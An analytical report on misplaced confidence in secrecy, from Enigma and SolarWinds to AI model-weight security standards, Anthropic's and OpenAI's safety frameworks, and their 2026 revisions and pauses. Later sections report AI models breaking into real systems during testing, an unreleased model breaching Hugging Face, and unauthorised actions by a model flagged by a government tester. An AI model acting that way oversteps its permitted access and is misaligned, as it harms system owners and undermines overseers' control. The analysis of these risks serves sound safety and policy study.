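The Germans nearly discovered early in the war that Enigma had been broken. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, describes how they captured Polish documents in 1939 that included decrypted German messages. Polish prisoners said that their side had broken Enigma, but those questioned couldn't explain how. German experts decided that the weak point was the way operators told each other a message's starting position. They changed that procedure in 1940 and increased the plug connections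 from six pairs to ten. The weakness was real, and after repairing it they stopped worrying. The army officer who held the documents was on bad terms with his counterpart at the high command and never showed them to him. The navy apparently never heard about the case.

The navy held its own inquiries, and *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) covers one that found no problems. By 1943 the signs of a compromise were much stronger. Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous between 3 and 11 August, and the same month a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading the U-boats' orders. The navy blamed radar and treason instead.

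According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, Dönitz found it "disquieting" in April 1943 that the Allies had located U-boats in an area where none had used its radio for days. His communications chief, Maertens, reassured him, and Maertens's successor, Stummel, maintained that repeated and thorough investigations had proved Enigma unbreakable. But Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, found that in the surviving inquiries the navy's investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously.

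In February 1943, a new wheel that would have made Enigma much harder to break was ready for production. German officials put off a decision on it because they still considered the machine secure, which looks like plain complacency.

Other German decisions do not fit well with complacency. In late 1942 the air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50% secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. The Germans laid an undersea cable to carry General Rommel's orders to North Africa, and they spread their traffic over many more keys (the machine's daily settings). Meyer argues that by 1944 they acted and spoke as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, but thought traitors were handing over the keys. Their precautions therefore addressed the wrong threat, though they still made the codebreakers' work harder. Meanwhile, they never lost confidence in a second cipher machine,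 which the Allies called Tunny and were also reading.

It is also unclear how differently Dönitz would have fought if he had known that Enigma was broken. He used radio to gather U-boats into groups, so he would still have needed some cipher, and replacing thousands of machines in wartime would have been slow. In 1944 the navy finally asked a lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within a few months he showed that an attacker who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy ordered new wheels, but too late to matter. After the war, senior German cryptographers still believed that nobody could have broken Enigma, and the public learned the truth only in the 1970s.

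### Naval Cypher No. 3

The Allies made a similar mistake even though they were reading the enemy's messages. The British and American navies used Naval Cypher No. 3 to organise their Atlantic convoys. It was a codebook whose number groups operators disguised with a second set of numbers. German naval codebreakers broke it in March 1942, according to The Independent's *Revealed*. By December they were reading 80% of the messages sent in it, sometimes seeing a convoy's orders 10 to 20 hours before it moved, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

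The Americans warned British naval intelligence in 1941 that its codes were insecure. By August 1942 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had discovered that the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3, yet the Admiralty didn't replace it until June 1943. The Independent says this led to thousands of deaths at sea. The ships lost included seven from a single convoy in May 1942. Some of the lost ships would probably have been sunk anyway, since the U-boats had other ways to find convoys.

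*Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a US Navy history, explains why the suspicion was hard to prove. The Germans often radioed U-boats to expect a convoy, but they could have learned about it from agents, aircraft, prisoners or the convoys' own radio chatter. On the night of 18 February 1943, they rearranged several groups of U-boats within 30 minutes, just in time to attack convoy ON 166, which alarmed the American analysts reading the U-boats' traffic. To prove a leak, the analysts had to match a German message to a particular Allied one, but they did not receive the Allied orders that rerouted convoys.

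The Germans also hid the evidence well. *Case of Presumed and Confirmed Compromise*, an appendix to the American records, lists the suspect German messages and notes that nearly all of them were in a cipher reserved for officers, which added a second layer of encipherment and was harder for the Allies to read. Early examples also made the leak look less dangerous than it was. In the six cases involving No. 3 listed in *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, the information took 2 to 20 days to appear in a German message, and by then much of it was probably useless for an attack.

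In May 1943 the analysts finally got access to the convoy files and matched three German messages to Allied dispatches. The navies introduced Naval Cypher No. 5 on 10 June, but by the autumn the Americans had shown that the Germans were reading some messages in the new cypher too.

Complacency explains little of this delay. Some of the people involved knew the cipher was weak, and in December 1942 the British added precautions that shut the Germans out for about two months. But replacing a cipher across two navies was expensive and complicated, and nobody wanted to order it without proof.

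### The Soviet bomb

The Manhattan Project had guards, censored mail and strict limits on what each worker could know. Two physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory still gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team in 1944, described the plutonium bomb in detail. Theodore Hall, an American still in his teens, passed on information about the same design. Neither man knew the other was spying. British officials had cleared Fuchs despite reports that he was a communist, and the Americans accepted their judgement. Both men had legitimate access to what they gave away, so stronger protection against outsiders would not have stopped them.

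American codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Hall years later by deciphering wartime Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Hall admitted nothing, and the government never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that it could read the cables. The public learned about him only in the 1990s.

By then the Soviet Union had long since tested its bomb, on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had expected it much later. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts:

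| Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same, five days before the test |

The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated an estimate of mid-1953 after the Soviets had already tested a bomb, three days before President Truman announced the test.

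Espionage can account for at most about half of the error. People who have studied the Soviet programme commonly credit spies with saving it one or two years, and the "most probable" date was wrong by almost four.

The United States and Britain had bought up the high-grade uranium ore outside America, and export controls kept related equipment from the Soviet Union. These measures hampered the Soviet nuclear programme, but much less than analysts believed. In 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons. The analysts rejected the idea that the Soviets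 were processing that much uranium because it didn't fit their estimate of Soviet reserves, which they had based on prewar geological surveys. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The same assumption led the analysts to conclude that without good ore, the Soviets could gain little from stolen designs or captured German scientists. A CIA report of July 1950, four months after a British court convicted Fuchs, still stated that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project had brought the Soviets no benefit.

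Some officials also thought little of Soviet ability. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years because he didn't believe Soviet industry could support the work. He could have believed this without trusting the Manhattan Project's security. Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

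The ore controls resemble partial security more closely than the guards at Los Alamos do. The controls were a real obstacle, but analysts who thought they were almost impossible to get past dismissed good evidence that the Soviets had done so. Officials could make the same mistake with AI if they assumed that a country short of advanced chips could do little with stolen weights.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software called Orion that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and hid its own code in an Orion update, so customers who installed the update also installed a back door for the spies. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The spies chose a smaller number of valuable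 targets among them, including US government agencies.

SolarWinds' chief executive at first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019, according to ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019*. He later moved the date back to as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The spies began inserting the back door in February 2020 and removed their code from SolarWinds' systems that June. SolarWinds noticed none of this. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion in its own network in November 2020 and traced it to Orion. It told SolarWinds on 12 December, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. The spies had therefore been active for 14 to 22 months before anyone understood what had happened.

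The US Justice Department almost caught the SolarWinds hackers six months before the breach became public. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a Wired report that in late May 2020 the department saw a server running a trial copy of Orion contact an unfamiliar system. It brought in outside investigators, who asked SolarWinds for help. The company's engineers found no vulnerability in their code, and in July the discussions stopped. In August the department bought Orion. Wired's sources took the purchase as a sign that the department no longer considered the software a threat. If so, the failure to find one kind of problem had reassured the department that there were no others, and it went on to rely more heavily on a compromised product.

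SolarWinds also had a public statement describing its security practices. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued the company for overstating its security. The SEC acknowledged during the case that SolarWinds had followed practices described in the statement, including access controls and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025)). It dropped the case in November 2025 "in the exercise of its discretion" (the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025)). A company can evidently describe its practices truthfully while foreign spies are inside its network, so a customer who reads the description as a promise of safety will be misled.

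### The stolen Microsoft key

A signing key is a secret string of data that a company's computers use to confirm that a user has logged in. In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

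Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It changed such keys by hand until this caused a major outage in 2021, then stopped changing them altogether without an automatic system in place. A separate flaw allowed a key for consumer accounts to open government mailboxes. The Board blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. This neglect does not necessarily show overconfidence, since managers could have understood the risk and still feared another outage more.

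The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its analysts noticed something odd in the mail system, and the next day a rule they had written, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated. They could investigate only because the department paid extra for detailed logs, which few other victims had.

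Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had used infected devices or stolen passwords, and it took ten days to discover the forged logins. On 6 September 2023 it published an explanation of how the hackers had got the key, saying that a computer had crashed in 2021, that the saved copy of its memory had included the key, and that the hackers had probably found it there through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of any such file containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November, but corrected the public explanation only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions and 188 days after publishing it.

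Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed because the errors had left customers thinking that Microsoft had found the security flaw, when they needed to know that it might still be unfixed. At the end of the review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

Of these secrets, Microsoft's key is the most like model weights. It was a file that somebody copied without leaving any trace Microsoft could find. The company learned of the theft only because the thieves used the key against a customer that was monitoring its accounts. If a thief ran stolen weights elsewhere, the developer would not have that chance to discover the theft.

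### Why good evidence failed to persuade

An inquiry that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found a real problem. Suppose an official sees a 10% chance that the enemy has broken a cipher. Then something happens that is three times as likely if the cipher is broken, which should raise the official's estimate to 25%. An inquiry then finds nothing. If it would miss 80% of real breaks, the estimate should fall only to 21%. But if the official believes it would miss only 10%, the estimate falls to about 3%, lower than before the suspicious event.

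The German study of Enigma after the capture of the Polish documents correctly concluded that an attack would need either a special machine or a long operation with punch cards. But the investigators underestimated how hard an enemy would try, and doubted that the Poles had gone to so much trouble. An AI developer could make the same mistake by hiring testers for two weeks and treating their failure as evidence that a state agency with a year to spend would also fail.

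More odd events don't necessarily reveal a compromise if the same innocent explanation covers them all. Better Allied radar could explain one surprised U-boat or 20, and the Allies did have good radar. They also encouraged the mistake by sending aircraft to "find" a U-boat whose position they already knew before attacking it. The American analysts made progress on Naval Cypher No. 3 only when they looked for details that matched a particular Allied dispatch, which agents and aircraft couldn't explain. A developer faces the same problem when a foreign laboratory produces an impressive new model. Theft could explain it, but so could good research or training on the answers of the developer's public model.

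Officials also asked for too much proof. If continuing to use a broken cipher is 20 times as bad as replacing it, it makes sense to replace it once the chance of a break passes 5%. The Allied navies waited until they were practically certain. People who would have to pay for the replacement, or explain why they hadn't ordered it sooner, have reasons to demand strong proof. Stummel was defending a system his own service ran. When the Board asked Microsoft about correcting its public account, the company replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice.

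Attackers can exploit trust in secrecy by limiting the evidence they leave. Microsoft believed that the hackers limited the number of mailboxes they opened to reduce the risk of detection. A government with stolen weights would have a similar reason to use them quietly rather than release a product that behaved suspiciously like the original.

### Secrets that held

These cases don't show how often trust in secrecy is mistaken, because they are famous for going wrong. In the same war, the Allies trusted the US Navy's best cipher machines and the British Typex machine. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* found no evidence that the Germans ever broke either, and the German navy seems never to have had reliable advance warning of a major Allied landing. The Germans had captured several Typex machines at Dunkirk, but without their wheels. After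 the war, German cryptanalysts defended their failure to read Typex by arguing that Enigma had been unbreakable too.

The Allies' most valuable secret, that they were reading Enigma, also lasted until the end of the war, although thousands of people knew part of it. But a secret can survive through luck, and Meyer concludes that this one hung "by a very slender thread". The Germans might have discovered it if they had questioned a few more prisoners or made better use of what they had heard. He warns against treating its survival as proof that the Allied security rules worked.

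The historical record is biased in both directions. Historians write more about spectacular failures than about ciphers that worked, which makes trust in secrecy look less justified than it is. But some secrets that seem to have been kept were probably stolen by people who were never caught, which has the opposite effect. We therefore cannot determine from known cases how likely a developer is to be wrong when it believes that its weights are safe.

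### Angleton's search for moles

Suspicion can also do serious damage. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954, had been a friend of Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who turned out to be a Soviet spy. In the 1960s a Soviet defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, persuaded Angleton that the Soviets had also placed a mole inside the CIA. Golitsyn warned that the Soviets would send fake defectors to discredit him. Angleton could dismiss anyone who contradicted the theory as part of the plot, much as the German navy could blame any loss on radar.

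The CIA locked up another defector, Yuri Nosenko, for more than three years before deciding he was genuine. Investigators ruined the careers of several loyal officers, and Congress later passed a law to compensate them. Operations against the Soviet Union suffered because officers distrusted the sources they were supposed to recruit. The search never found the high-level mole Angleton expected, and the CIA's director forced Angleton out in 1974.

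The reaction against Angleton's mole hunt may also have caused harm. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviets in 1985, and the agency soon lost many of its best Soviet sources. It didn't catch him until 1994. One common explanation for the delay is that nobody at the CIA wanted to start another mole hunt.

The harm done by a false suspicion depends largely on how people act on it. Angleton suspected individuals, who couldn't prove their innocence. An AI developer that treated its foreign-born researchers this way could drive out people it needs, including those who would help it notice a real theft. Replacing a key or examining a log does much less harm if the suspicion is wrong. The State Department's analysts had followed up false alarms from Big Yellow Taxi before June 2023 without ending anyone's career.

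## Security standards in AI safety frameworks, and whether meeting them licenses riskier models

A frontier safety framework consists mainly of if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have a certain level of protection in place before releasing it or, in some cases, continuing to train it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that by early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

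Read literally, a rule against releasing a model before its weights are secure doesn't imply that releasing it afterwards is wise. But once a company has met the standard, its own framework gives it no further security reason to wait, so its executives may treat meeting the standard as permission to release the model.

Security requirements also rise in steps, while models improve more gradually. Suppose the theft of a model would do 10 units of harm when the model has just crossed one threshold, and 40 units when it is about to cross the next, where a stricter standard begins. If the chance of theft stays at 20%, the expected harm grows from 2 units to 8, even though the company has complied with its framework throughout.

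### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two grades, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* pairs each capability with one of RAND's security levels. The table gives the levels in the September 2025 version.

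| Developer | If a model can... | Then the developer's framework calls for... |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections |
| | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | ASL-3 protections over more uses; roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the industry |
| | Replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Experimental security projects and close logging of AI development; roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the industry |
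| OpenAI | Reach the High grade, for example in cybersecurity | Safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before release |
| | Reach the Critical grade | The same during development, even if OpenAI never releases the model |
| Google DeepMind | Give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | SL2 |
| | Substantially speed up AI research | SL3 |
| | Fully automate AI research | SL4 |

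OpenAI's standard leaves the most to judgement. A group of its leaders advises on which safeguards a model needs, top management can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both name SL4, the security level meant to stop standard operations by leading state agencies, but neither commits to it unconditionally. Anthropic says it can't commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on other developers doing something similar.

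### ASL-3 and the attackers it leaves out

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic science training make weapons of mass destruction, but it had not established this.

The security half of the standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most people who might try to steal its weights. These include criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. The standard does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can devise new kinds of attack using flaws nobody else knows about.

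Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That may well be right about weapons, which a capable state can already make. But a state that stole Claude Opus 4 would also have gained a leading American model without paying to develop it, and the standard does not account for that.

Anthropic had narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. The amendment excluded everyone working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In its public log of changes, Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

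Anthropic argued that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have access to a model without effective safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to give them that access. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For models that automate AI research, it considered sabotage by the model itself a bigger danger than theft.

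The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to both the change and its timing. Outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the new exclusion covered, and he thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals commonly get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that can't keep its own staff from stealing the weights may not be able to stop criminals. Greenblatt also pointed out that ASL-3 has to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, including some that could greatly speed up AI research for whoever stole them.

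Greenblatt took the timing as a sign that Anthropic's defences had fallen short of the old standard. He conceded that there might be an innocent explanation, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. He also thought that somewhat weaker security for Claude Opus 4 mattered little in itself, because the risks from models of that generation were still fairly low.

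### The end of the promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". It dropped this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

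Anthropic still promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but presented SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry. It committed to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that they are safe, or if all its competitors at that capability level have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched.

The earlier promise was weaker than it sounded because, as Williams and Freund explain, it always had an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. They note that version 3.0 lowered none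 of the protections already in place.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, without announcing any change to the security it requires for weights. In April it clarified that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it to, and it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of weapon. In version 3.4, it specified that a model does not cross the threshold for automated research if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. It also now promises unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of sharing them with all regular-clearance staff.

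This record may show that meeting a standard licenses riskier work, that the standard forces improvements a developer wouldn't otherwise make, or that the developer rewrites the standard when it gets in the way.

### Karnofsky on what the standard achieved

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has given an unusually detailed inside account of how the policy affected security. He helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and now works for Anthropic, so he has reasons to defend both the idea and the company. But he spends much of the account criticizing the policy and his own earlier views, which makes it more credible.

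Karnofsky thinks ASL-3 pushed Anthropic to expand its capacity for security work more aggressively, concentrate more on protecting model weights, and put much more effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He approves of the first change and has mixed feelings about the other two. He is no longer sure that weights were the best thing to prioritise, and worries that the company underinvested in "unsexy" security, meaning the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. Something similar happened at Y-12, where installing new protection left fewer people to maintain the existing protection.

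Staffing figures suggest that the standard also worked partly as a target. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security. When it activated the standard, it put the figure at 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. This may be a coincidence, but a company that hired only until it met the minimum would also end up just above 5%.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the standard required. According to Karnofsky, some thought it required that even technical employees with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such people. He believes Anthropic would probably meet this weaker requirement even without its limits on outgoing data. If so, those limits, which took so much of the company's effort, went beyond what the amended standard required.

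The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, did much less to focus people's work. Staff generally understood that these levels would require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build this protection in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed Anthropic doing this alone because he expected competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity, and thought the company would look alarmist when it couldn't yet prove that its models were dangerous.

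With no achievable target, preparations became less urgent. Anthropic could gamble on measures that were unlikely to work, or improve its security gradually and hope that it wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, since the opposite conclusion could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, a security standard that is too hard to meet may make a developer less honest with itself about how dangerous its models are. He now favours goals that are ambitious but achievable.

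His account supports the idea that a standard can force improvements, but Anthropic has also improved its security without one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide drive that began in early April 2026, after the company had dropped its promise to pause. The security team had decided that the company's exposure was "growing faster than our defenses", partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused work on most new product features. Version 3.0 included a public roadmap of security goals, but no threshold required the company to put other work aside.

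The April drive also shows that fear of attack can slow a developer down. Studies of motorists suggest that people compensate for protection mainly when they had already changed their behavior in response to the risk, as Anthropic had here. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their earlier jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Better security did license other work in a small way, but much of that work was on product features, and Anthropic doesn't say that the extra security led it to train a more dangerous model.

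### Moving the bar before reaching it

The two main changes to Anthropic's policy both fit the suspicion that developers rewrite standards that get in their way. The May 2025 amendment came days before the company needed to meet the standard. In Version 3.0, Anthropic rewrote the requirement for state-proof security because it expected the requirement to become binding, but it did so well in advance. Karnofsky began pushing for Version 3.0 in February 2025, before Anthropic had activated ASL-3. He wanted to avoid a last-minute change, which he feared would teach other developers that they could scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

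Anthropic was already getting close to one threshold, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, it judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do this, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Crossing it would not have required better security than ASL-3, but Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

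Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the policy, replied to Karnofsky that all of this was foreseeable. By his account, Anthropic employees told him the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. Habryka, who describes his background in computer security as amateur, told them this goal was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. He says nearly all of them dismissed this, and some told him to defer to the company's head of security.

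Karnofsky's account partly supports him. Karnofsky says he already believed that state-proof security was out of reach if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, because he thought it useful to start from a consensus that such security was desirable and work towards it. He also expected companies to object to any requirement they couldn't meet. That was a reasonable hope, but it meant that outsiders saw a firm commitment in what one of its main proponents considered closer to an aspiration.

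Habryka also says that the commitment affected how people thought about the AI race. He says people told him many times that it was vital to beat China. When he answered that China would simply steal the weights, they replied that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some people would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how unlikely state-proof security was.

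This is rare testimony that trust in weight security encouraged people to support racing, when that security did not yet exist. But it is one critic's memory of private conversations. The people he spoke to may have favoured racing for other reasons and used the commitment to answer an awkward objection.

### The work that stopped in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical grade for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at this grade can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including stronger protection for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI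 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, along with many other jobs involving Astra. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

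The Critical threshold was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical grade, and that the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's announcement gives both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for urgency, so it is hard to say what the threshold would have achieved alone.

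Anthropic also stopped some work. On 30 July, it had reported that its models got into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The April security drive had largely overlooked cybersecurity tests, especially those run by other organisations.

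These pauses count against the simplest version of the licensing argument, in which a developer goes ahead with riskier models once it has met its security standard. Anthropic stopped some work even though it already had ASL-3 protections and no longer had a general promise to pause. However, both companies were mainly worried about their models escaping, not being stolen. A developer could be careful about escape, which had just embarrassed it in public, and still be complacent about theft, which might leave no trace.

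Astra is also the closest case to the pattern that would support licensing, in which a developer holds a model back, improves its protection and then releases it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical grade and set out stronger safeguards for release. The company has since released Astra models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, announced in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

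The safeguards did, in a sense, license the release, but they increased the total risk only if OpenAI would otherwise have withheld Astra. It seems much more likely that without the rule OpenAI would have released the same model sooner and with less protection. Anthropic's decision to drop SL4 as a requirement suggests something similar about weight security, because a company that plans to build its most capable models with or without state-proof security isn't relying on that security to justify building them.

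The worry that meeting a security standard licenses riskier models is more serious when a developer can lower the standard to suit its plans. If Greenblatt's suspicion about May 2025 is correct, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a standard it had just made easier to meet, and outsiders heard only that the new protections were in place. The release would then have gained credibility from a security upgrade smaller than the original policy had led people to expect.

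Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August 2026 OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the new approach will build on the old one and go further. It had at least paused work under the existing rules before rewriting them.

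The two companies' records suggest that a developer will follow its own security standard when doing so means a delay of weeks, but rewrite it when the delay would be years. This pattern is tentative because it rests on so few decisions, but it matches Karnofsky's view that only achievable goals motivate people. It also means that the standards most likely to survive are those that don't require protection against the strongest attackers.

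### How a security rating goes stale

Because attackers improve, a developer's claim to have met a standard such as ASL-3 can become false without any change at the company.

AISI published an example on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models practise attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened defences, and its designers had not planted a weakness for the attacker to find. Both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, which required them to do their own security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

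RAND assumes the amateurs at the bottom of its scale can spend up to $1,000 on an operation, so they could afford $168. But an amateur could not simply repeat the result. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real developer has staff and software watching for intruders, and may keep its weights on systems harder to reach than any in the simulation. The test therefore doesn't show that anyone can steal a leading developer's weights for $168.

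AI models that can develop new chains of attack using unknown flaws undermine one of the distinctions on which ASL-3 depends. In 2025, Anthropic could assume that only states and about ten other groups had this ability, and it left those attackers out of the standard. If criminals get hold of such a model, by stealing one or by defeating its safeguards, they will still belong to a class of attackers that ASL-3 is supposed to stop, but they will have abilities that it was not designed to withstand.

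The risk of theft could then rise steeply. In the earlier toy model, four serious attempts a year, each with a one-in-twenty chance of success, gave an 18% chance of a theft within a year. If AI tools tripled the number of attempts and doubled each one's chance of success, that figure would rise to 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%, with the same defences.

Defenders can use these models too. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so a developer might stay as secure as it is now, or even become more secure, if it keeps upgrading its defences and doesn't just maintain its existing controls. Anthropic's current policy promises measures at least as robust as its present ones, but declines to guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers". Anthropic could keep every control it had in May 2025 and its model weights could still be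 much easier to steal. Anyone relying on a security rating therefore needs to know when the developer last tested its defences, and whether the testers had AI models as capable as those an attacker could use today.

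## What AI developers say about their security, compared with reviews and incidents

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. Anthropic had said that it was not safe from capable states, so the reviews are not evidence that it overstated its protection against them. They would be good evidence of overstatement by OpenAI if it had claimed such protection. Most of the dispute is about Anthropic's claims about weaker attackers, which are harder to check.

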